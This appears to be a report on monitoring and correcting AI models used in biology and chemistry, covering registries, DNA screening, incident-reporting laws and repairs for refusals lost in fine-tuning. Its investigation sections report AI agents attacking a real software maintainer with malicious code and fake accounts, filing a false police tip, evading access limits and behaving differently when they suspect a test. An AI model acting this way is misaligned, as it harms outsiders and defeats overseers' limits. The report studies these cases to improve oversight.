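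About 23% of the models in the newer count have open weights. (The match with the 23% rated "Red" is a coincidence.) In the same count, 46% share their training data and 28% share their training code, which gives outsiders another way to make a copy. Only 3.8% are available solely through a programming interface, which would let the developer log every request.

### Registries of models and their descendants

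When someone finds a fault in a base model, a registry can show which other models may have inherited it. Epoch AI's database records these links. Of its 1,196 models, 253 are fine-tuned versions of another model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, a family of protein language models. If a researcher found that ESM-2 made wrong predictions about a class of toxins, they could look up the 58 models and write to the teams that made them.

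Those teams would then have to warn their own users, whom the registry doesn't list. The registry also leaves out models that nobody has described in a paper, including most of those that drug companies build for themselves. It could be missing many derivatives. The audit of public fine-tunes described earlier started from about 2,700 derivatives of just four small general models, all on one website.

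RAND is building an observatory that will search the web for new biological tools and assess their risks. The public will see summaries, while trusted governments will get the detailed assessments. The Global Risk Index also holds back detail by not naming the tools it assessed, as the *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* points out. A public list of the 13 "Red" tools would show someone planning an attack which tools to get, but without one, a laboratory can't find out whether it uses any of them. Writing privately to the 13 developers would avoid giving attackers that list and would partly solve the laboratories' problem.

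### Outside testing

Anyone can test an open-weight model, including in ways that a company hosting a model might forbid. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions while still answering harmless ones. Developers and users can see a model's results on such a test as soon as the testers publish them.

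Testers can't assess a model that outputs DNA by counting refusals, so they have to measure what it can do, including after someone has tampered with it. Outside researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 human viruses, the kind of data its developers had excluded from training. According to Chan and colleagues, the model became modestly able to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade immunity. This was a valuable warning about data filtering, but the developers couldn't use it to protect the copies already in circulation.

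It is better to run this test before release. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before publishing their weights and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Even a thorough test covers only the versions the testers had. It can't show how a particular user has changed a private copy or what anyone is using the model for.

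### Logs that customers keep

A drug company that runs a model on its own servers can log every question and answer, and its staff can audit the logs much as a developer would. The contract determines what the developer learns. It could require the company to report monthly counts of uses and known errors for each version, promptly disclose any serious incident, and release particular records during an investigation. The developer could then warn its other customers without naming the company or its compounds.

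Some warning signs can be detected without reading the content. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) suggests monitoring the use of sensitive biological data for signs such as a sudden surge in downloads, access from an unexpected country or unusual activity the week before someone leaves their job. A customer could apply the same checks to a model and pass on only the alerts to the developer. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that false alarms are likely because nobody has good records of normal activity to compare with, and that organisations often resist audit logs as an administrative burden.

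This arrangement can't be extended to open-weight models, whose users may never have been in contact with the developer.

### Public error reports and the literature

Users of an open model often report faults on its public code page, where the developer and other users can read them and try to reproduce the problem. Papers contain more thorough criticism. For example, Chan and colleagues cite studies showing that the sequences Evo 2 generates poorly preserve several features of real genomes, including their repeated elements and long-range organisation. This matters to biologists who plan to use such sequences in place of real ones.

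But nobody will notify that biologist. A paper about the fault reaches only the people who read it, often many months after the researchers noticed the problem. A laboratory that has used the same downloaded copy of the model for a year has little reason to look for such a paper. Researchers also have little incentive to write up an error that wasted an afternoon.

Corrections to published research could also reveal model failures. If a paper's conclusion turns out to rest on a model's wrong prediction, both the paper's readers and the model's other users need to know. To reach those users, the correction would have to name the model and version, and somebody would have to add it to the model's entry in a registry.

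### Laboratory accidents and near misses

A laboratory's safety officer may learn of a spill or exposure within minutes, regardless of which AI model the scientists used or where it ran. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Sudarshan and Hersman, proposes a central registry of biological incidents and near misses that involve AI. It would build on existing reporting systems, such as the US Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. The registry could alert the model's developer, if it can identify them, and publish a summary for everyone else.

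For an accident registry to help monitor these models, its forms would have to record whether a model suggested any part of the procedure, and which version. GovAI expects AI to bring more hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories into science, and these groups may work partly outside normal safety rules. They are also the least likely to have a safety officer who will file a report. The registry would not include the most common failures, such as a wrong prediction that wastes a month of work but hurts no one.

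### Orders for DNA

Someone can use a model privately to design a gene or a virus, but the design is only text until someone makes the DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from commercial companies, which compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences. A 2024 framework made this screening part of US policy. Because these companies see both the sequence and the customer, they may catch someone who used an open-weight model that nobody was monitoring.

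Screening of DNA orders has often relied on similarity to known hazards, but AI can now design proteins that keep a harmful function while their sequences look quite different. Researchers who find a gap in screening can tell the screening companies privately, so that the companies can fix it before the details become public. Chan and colleagues also note that benchtop machines increasingly allow laboratories to make DNA themselves, which could bypass a commercial company's checks.

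The main limitation of screening DNA orders as a way to monitor models is that the company doesn't know which model designed a sequence, or whether a model was involved. When the company flags an order, it questions the customer, but the model's developer isn't told. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, says it has developed a metadata standard that would let DNA companies see what an AI-generated sequence is meant to do. If the same record included the model and version, a company could tell the developer that several suspicious orders had come from one release.

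DNA screening won't reveal ordinary mistakes, such as an enzyme design that doesn't work. It also doesn't cover toxic chemicals made without DNA, or bad medical advice.

### Signed designs and checks on whole sessions

A DNA company could learn much more from a record that travels with the design. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a prototype that produces one. The software checks plans for editing the human genome before anyone orders the DNA. It examines five features of each plan: the genetic material to insert, where it will go, the type of edit, whether children could inherit the change, and the scale. It ignores the user's explanation of the plan. It then allows the plan, refuses it or sends it for human review.

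The result goes into a signed "design passport". The software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the plan by even one letter, and signs the hash and the verdict with a secret key. If a scientist gets a harmless plan approved and then swaps in a different gene before ordering, the new plan's hash won't match the one in the passport, and automated ordering software can reject the order.

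Checking each plan separately would miss someone who divides a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps, for example by splitting one huge edit into many small ones. A session monitor therefore checks a series of requests together. In tests, it caught the split-up attacks it was built to detect, but those tests give little evidence of how it would handle attacks its designers didn't think of.

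Other results are mixed. The team's best classifier for inserted material detected 72% of stand-ins for toxins (95% range 43% to 89%), with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The team hasn't connected this classifier to the released software, which uses a simpler comparison. Language models were a poor substitute, as three of the five tested flagged no more than 5% of the toxin stand-ins on which they gave a verdict.

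BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. By the rule of three, that would put the rate of wrong refusals below about 1%. But Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they generated all 288 from three templates, and 280 of them differ only in the name of one gene. If the plans amount to only three independent tests, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

The prototype is a long way from a working safeguard. The signing key sits in the same process as the screening software, nobody has tried to break into an installed copy, and the team hasn't shown that it works with independently developed design tools. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the prototype out, so it would affect them only if DNA companies demanded a passport with every order.

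BioFirewall's audit log may be useful sooner, because it makes changes to customer-held records easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite it and recalculate the hashes, or delete the last few entries. To guard against this, the customer could send the developer the latest hash and the number of entries every Friday. These reveal nothing about the customer's compounds, but if the developer later had to inspect the log, it could tell whether anyone had altered earlier entries since the hash was sent. It still couldn't tell whether the customer had logged everything.

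### Open release or managed access

Much of the evidence in the earlier sections on fine-tuning exists because researchers could download the models, change them and compare the results. This is the best argument for openness as a safety measure. Bengio and colleagues agree that more outside scrutiny makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, but does not guarantee it. In biology, for example, the studies of Evo 2 exposed both a weak safeguard and poor output.

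Open weights also let a scientist repeat an analysis years later with the same model, whereas a hosted version may have changed or disappeared. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and a laboratory can adapt a model it could not have afforded to train. These benefits are fairly certain, while the harm from open biological models is still mostly a forecast. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that research on that harm was at an early stage and often speculative, and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

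The evidence has since become more worrying, but it remains mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. Yet in a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Researchers have used Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, though no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. She was more concerned about open-source biological tools than about those that companies keep to themselves.

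Carter and Butchello argue for managed access, with stricter checks on users for riskier tools. They sort tools into four levels and would release only the lowest-risk level fully and openly. For the others, the developer can offer access through a hosted interface, which lets it monitor use and keep safeguards in place. The developer can then serve more people with lighter checks than if it handed over the weights. Similarly, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its own data and biological tools.

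These examples show that managed access is workable, but not how much misuse it prevents. Carter and Butchello based their framework on case studies, interviews and a workshop. The Anthropic cases described earlier show that determined users can get around access rules. Managed access can also exclude honest scientists who lack a well-known employer, a problem that Carter and Butchello take seriously.

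Controlling the most dangerous data might make some of this unnecessary. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave nearly all biological data open and restrict new data in four tiers of increasing sensitivity. The top tier would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. If people couldn't get the data needed to fine-tune a model for harm, releasing its weights would be safer. The experiment with Evo 2 supports the idea that such data matter, but it also shows how hard they are to control, because sequences from many human viruses are already public. The proposal would also need revision if models can learn the same abilities from ordinary sequences.

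The case for openness is much stronger for a model with little potential for misuse. The Global Risk Index assessed 57 tools, chosen from the most capable, and found that about half needed no immediate action. For the riskier ones, it makes sense to start with hosted access and widen it in stages, because a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back. Judging each release only by the risk it adds is not enough, since small increases compound. Ten releases that each raised the risk of misuse by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

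## Investigating a signal, notifying authorities and correcting the model

A signal from users, an audit, a new test or a stranger who downloaded the model gives the developer reason to suspect a problem. Somebody then has to judge how urgent it is, find the cause, tell the people affected and correct the model. These jobs overlap, because a developer who waits for proof before warning anyone may leave a dangerous model in use for weeks.

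### Triage

For the hypothetical chemistry model with twelve reports of wrong hazard classifications, an investigator would start by reading all twelve, comparing each answer with a supplier's safety data sheet and noting which version of the model gave it. A few may be duplicates or user mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues describe triage as separating false alarms from genuine incidents, then giving each genuine one a severity level that determines who handles it. AI developers have no common severity scale, so two companies may rate the same incident differently. The level should depend more on the harm an error could cause than on how many people report it.

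The developer also has to decide what to do with the model during the investigation. Suppose it classifies 1,000 compounds a day and its error rate has risen from 2% to 4%. Each day of investigation adds about 20 extra wrong classifications, or 280 over two weeks. The developer could add a warning to every classification the same day and remove it if the suspicion proves unfounded. If a model had produced instructions for making a nerve agent, it would make more sense to switch off that service before investigating.

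GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that outsiders know little about how developers escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk. It recommends that developers set up processes for this after release and decide in advance which response goes with each level of capability.

### How drug safety judges cause

When a patient has a bad reaction, investigators ask whether it began after she took the drug, whether it eased when she stopped (dechallenge), whether it came back when she took the drug again (rechallenge), and whether something else could explain it.

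Naranjo and colleagues turned these questions into a ten-item scale in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981). A drug that scores 9 or more is classed as a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 as a probable cause, 1 to 4 as a possible cause, and 0 or less as a doubtful one. Here is how six of the items might be scored for the patient whose skin blistered two weeks after she started an epilepsy drug. The other four score 0 in her case.

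| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Have others conclusively reported this reaction? | Yes | +1 |
| Did it begin after she took the drug? | Yes | +2 |
| Did it improve when she stopped? | Yes | +1 |
| Did it return when she took the drug again? | Nobody tried | 0 |
| Could anything else have caused it? | No | +2 |
| Did a test confirm the reaction? | Yes, a biopsy | +1 |
| Total | Probable | 7 |

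If she had also started an antibiotic that week, the answer about other causes would subtract one point instead of adding two. Her total would drop to 4, and the drug would be only a possible cause. Giving her the drug again (rechallenge) could help to show whether it was the cause, but no doctor would risk that after a reaction that can kill.

### Replaying the case on a model

Trying to reproduce a suspected failure usually harms nobody, so the developer starts by running the exact input many times on the same version of the model, with the same settings and tools. The developer then changes one thing at a time, for instance by switching off a plugin or removing the earlier conversation.

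Running the input on the base model shows whether specialisation is responsible.

| Specialised model | Base model | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the error | Answers correctly | The fine-tuning | Test earlier fine-tuned versions and examine the training data |
| Repeats the error | Makes the same error | A fault in the base model | Warn the base model's developer, who can alert others that build on it |
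| Doesn't repeat it | Either result | Chance, a tool that has changed, a server fault or a mistaken report | Run it more often and check the logs |

The comparison is fair only if the base model has the same instructions and tools as the fine-tuned model. Otherwise, a fault in a plugin could look like a fault in the fine-tuning. A protein model trained from scratch has no base model, so the nearest substitute is an earlier version, or one trained without the suspect data.

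Developers who hold both sets of weights can go a step further. Naranjo's scale gives a point if a larger dose makes the reaction worse, and a developer can vary the "dose" of fine-tuning by building models part of the way between the two:

θ(α) = θ_base + α × (θ_specialised − θ_base)

The model at α = 0 is the base model, and the model at α = 1 is the specialised one. An error that becomes steadily more common as α rises probably comes from the fine-tuning. The test can be inconclusive, because some intermediate models may work badly for reasons that don't apply to the base or specialised model.

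A few replays reveal very little because the model's answers vary randomly between runs. If the model gives the wrong answer in 5% of runs, ten replays will all come out correct 60% of the time, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Comparing two models takes more runs. If the specialised model is wrong in 12 of 100 runs and the base model in 3 of 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so the result is decent evidence but not conclusive. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not always remove it, because small rounding differences between servers can still change an answer.

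A replay also needs most of the details in a good incident report, along with the exact weights, the standing instructions, each tool's output and the type of server that ran the request.

Tool results are the easiest records to forget to save. If the model looked up a compound in a database in May and the database's owners corrected the entry in June, a replay in July will give the right answer and the investigator will wrongly blame the original error on chance. Storing the tool's original reply lets the investigator use it in the replay. Model weights are fairly cheap to store, since a year of weekly versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, at about 16 gigabytes each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. But a small company that builds on a hosted base model depends on the provider to keep the old version running.

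Sidhu and colleagues also propose keeping organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. They warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not preserve enough information for an investigation.

Even a perfect replay proves only that the model gives the wrong answer, not that the answer caused the accident. The chemist may have put the two bottles on the same shelf before asking the model. To find out, an investigator would need the time of the query, the laboratory notebook and an interview with the chemist, much as someone investigating a suspected drug reaction needs to establish when the patient took her first pill.

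### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The most detailed public replay so far concerns a general model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models carry out cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, states that staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

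In the worst run, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The model's written reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise, which suggested that the model had innocently misunderstood where it was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the record just before the attack and edited the summary that the model used as its memory of earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns,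 while another program imitated the tools' replies so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 31%).

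Correcting the facts changed the model's answers but not its actions, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. An explicit ban had a much larger effect. Anthropic had seen something similar in its own incidents. When Anthropic edited a record to make clearer that the setting wasn't a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the case on other models, which serves the same purpose as the base-model test. Six of the seven often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause harm. The fault is therefore not limited to one model, although the result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in just three.

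Some models recognised or suspected that they were being tested, which limited what the team could learn. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it too often recognised the replay as a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. The replay also couldn't show which part of Mythos 5's training was responsible for its behaviour, because finding that out would take detailed knowledge of the training.

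The method of editing the record is worth copying for scientific models. Suppose an agent that manages a chemical store keeps putting an oxidiser beside a solvent. The developer could add a line to the agent's record saying that one bottle is an oxidiser. If the agent then separates them, it lacked that fact, and better data may fix the problem. If it correctly answers that the pair is dangerous but still shelves them together, more training on chemistry probably won't help.

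The case also shows the risk of accepting a model's own explanation of why it did something. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

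### The false police tip

On 18 July, ten days before AISI's discovery, another Claude model did something much less dangerous that went unnoticed for far longer. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text, in which the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page had no description. Anthropic's instructions had banned purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

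The company found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and published its account two days later. The police found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

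By those dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident and another nine to tell the police, a total delay of 81 days. A shorter reporting deadline could have reduced only the last nine. To shorten the first 72, somebody would have had to check the logs sooner, or the test system would have had to raise an alarm whenever the model submitted a form. AISI's team caught its incident by monitoring what left the network. If an agent orders chemicals or runs equipment, a laboratory could similarly check each order as it goes out.

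Anthropic's response covered most of what one would want after a confirmed failure. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with related behaviour, such as getting around limits on paid data, and reports that the company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and began changing the model's training.

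Any such response should include a search of old records for the same fault, because the first case that somebody notices is often not the first to occur. Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access in August, but the incident had occurred in January.

### What the law requires developers to report

Whether a developer has to report a failure depends on how the law defines an incident. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The newer laws are narrower and mostly require harm to have happened, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The table follows their account, except for New York's 72-hour figure, which comes from the governor's announcement when she signed the law in December 2025.

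| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
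| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

An earlier version of the New York law would have tied reporting to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars of damage.

The European deadlines, which apply to high-risk systems, don't bind anyone yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems. The duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Medical devices already have their own reporting rules in both Europe and the United States.

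The EU text allows a developer to send an incomplete first report and finish it later, so not knowing the cause does not justify failing to report. The developer must also tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A practical way to handle this is to save an untouched copy of the model before trying any fix.

In both the EU and California, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the false tip, so it would have met a 15-day deadline despite the 81 days in total. Neither of the two 2026 incidents appears to be reportable under California's definition, because nobody was hurt and the law's clause on deception concerns a model that deceives its own developer, whereas Mythos 5 tried to deceive outsiders. Similarly, if a biology model stopped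 refusing harmful requests, its developer would usually not have to report this until someone used the model's answers to cause harm.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could check whether a company's list of incidents is complete. The six include Google and OpenAI, which both build scientific models, but no universities or small biotechnology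 companies.

### Scientific models outside these laws

Most specialised scientific models probably fall outside all of these rules. The EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's protein model would normally qualify, at least until someone sells it for another purpose, such as diagnosis. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a commercial product like GPT-Rosalind-5.5, whose customers are mostly researchers.

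A model that isn't exempt may still not count as high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include hiring, education, policing and running critical infrastructure, but not advising chemists. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the amendment didn't change that duty. It seldom applies to those who fine-tune such models, because under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

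Few fine-tunes come near that threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold corresponds to about 5 trillion. A chemistry group that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens would use about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion base pairs, so its training took about

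6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fiftieth of California's threshold. The law also covers only general-purpose models, and a genome model arguably isn't one. Computing power is a poor measure of danger here, since a small model that designs toxins could do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements.

American drug regulation leaves a similar gap. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs explicitly excludes drug discovery. This is partly reasonable, because a compound that a model wrongly recommends still has to pass animal and human trials. But those trials protect patients, not the chemist who makes the compound.

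A developer outside all these laws can still notify the base model's developer, the site that hosts the weights and the users, who all have reasons to know. For scientists, the notice has to cover past use as well as future use, because a laboratory may already have a year of results that rely on the model's error. A useful notice would therefore name the affected versions, the dates and the kind of question, so that people can work out which results to check again.

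### Corrections and how to check them

The quickest corrections are usually the easiest to undo, which makes them a good place to start.

| Correction | When it suits | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Users can catch the error themselves | Ask a sample of users whether they rechecked old results; see whether later logs show the same mistake going unchallenged |
| Narrower access, or one function switched off | The failure is dangerous for certain users or tasks | Send test requests from accounts that should no longer get through |
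| Rollback to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | Run the failing cases and the full test set on the restored version |
| Retraining | The training data were wrong | Test the failing cases, similar cases kept out of training, and everything else |
| Repair without full retraining | Fine-tuning weakened refusals | Test harmful requests, harmless requests and accuracy in the field |
| Withdrawal | Nothing else makes the model safe enough | Try every route to the model; ask customers to confirm that they have deleted their copies |

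Rolling a model back to an earlier version also restores that version's faults. If version 2.1 fixed a dangerous error about peroxides but broke the classification of acids, returning to 2.0 corrects the classification and brings back the peroxide error. Developers can't roll back or withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies, so they can only issue warnings and release new versions.

If the developer retrains the model with the twelve misclassified compounds added to the training data, it will very likely get all twelve right, but this is almost no evidence that it will classify other corrosive liquids correctly. It would be better to train on some compounds from the affected class and test on others.

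The number of tests needed to check a fix depends on how often the fault appears. If a question used to trigger the error in 30% of runs, an uncorrected model would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing 20 runs without it, so 20 clean runs are good evidence that the fix works for that question. For an error that occurs at random once in 10,000 uses, the developer would need about 30,000 clean runs.

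### Repairing refusals after fine-tuning

Retraining from the beginning can take days and requires the original data. Researchers have proposed dozens of quicker ways to restore refusals, but have mostly tested them on different models with different measures. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library that runs many of these methods under the same tests.

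Researchers first fine-tuned four small models on ordinary data from up to five fields each, giving 16 combinations of model and field. They measured each model's average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests, and it fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points. Medical data lowered it by 15.7 and 23.8 points in the two models tested, and programming data lowered it by 64.5 points in one model but only 0.3 in another. The choice of test affected the measured refusal rate as much as the field did. One medical model refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another, so a developer who used only the first set would have thought it fairly safe.

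SafeTune's simplest repair works on the weights. The developer takes a version of the base model with extra safety training, subtracts the base model to get a "safety direction", and adds some of it to the fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + α × (θ_safer − θ_base)

The team tried this and two related methods on a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. HarmBench and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests, and MedMCQA is a set of medical exam questions.

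| Version | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Correct, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task Arithmetic (α = 0.2) | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge, which adjusts some layers of the model more than others, did best and took 4.3 seconds. It recovered about half of the refusals lost in fine-tuning without lowering the exam score. But the repaired model still failed to refuse 28% of HarmBench requests, more than twice the 13% before fine-tuning. That repair wouldn't be enough for a model that could help someone make a nerve agent.

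Applying the repair too strongly did far more damage than the fine-tuning. With Task Arithmetic at full strength, the model refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and got 20.7% of the exam questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A second case shows why the tests have to match the model's field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model to advise on loans. Its refusal rate on a general set of harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on requests designed to get it to discriminate, the rate fell from 8.3% to zero. The repair, combined with an adjustment to the model's internal activity as it ran, brought that rate back to 8.3%, which was still poor. The developer of a chemistry model who checked only general requests could miss a similar loss on questions about explosives.

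The available repairs depend on what the developer or customer controls. A developer that still has its training data can repeat the fine-tuning with a method that preserves the model's refusals. A developer that has only the finished weights and suitable reference models can try a patch like SafeMerge. A customer who can't change the weights can only add filters or, if the provider allows it, adjust the model's internal activity as it runs.

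The evidence has gaps that matter for scientific models. Seth and colleagues ran each comparison once, with a single random seed, although repeated fine-tuning runs can give noticeably different safety scores. They didn't test harmful requests spread over several turns, where medical models did worst in the Japanese test. It is also unknown whether a repair lasts through the next round of fine-tuning, or works on a model trained by somebody else. The medical results leave out harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from the model refusing too much. SafeTune can package each repaired model as a numbered version and hold it back until it passes set limits, which at least makes a failed repair easy to reverse.

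### Deciding to withdraw a model

Withdrawing a model is technically simple if the developer hosts it, but it costs money and disappoints customers, so it helps to decide beforehand what would justify it. Companies have mostly avoided setting such conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most policies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Seven companies scored zero on the role of internal auditors.

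These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company with a vague policy might still act quickly. Some companies may also have revised their policies since they were scored. A vague policy can cover failures that nobody foresaw, but it leaves the decision to people who will be under commercial pressure when they make it.

A small developer could write a rule that leaves much less room for argument. If a biology model complies with any planted request for help with a weapon, the safety officer suspends it that day, without needing approval from the sales department. Two named people outside the product team can restore it, but only after a corrected version has refused 300 such requests in a row. By the rule of three, that would put its failure rate on such requests below 1%.
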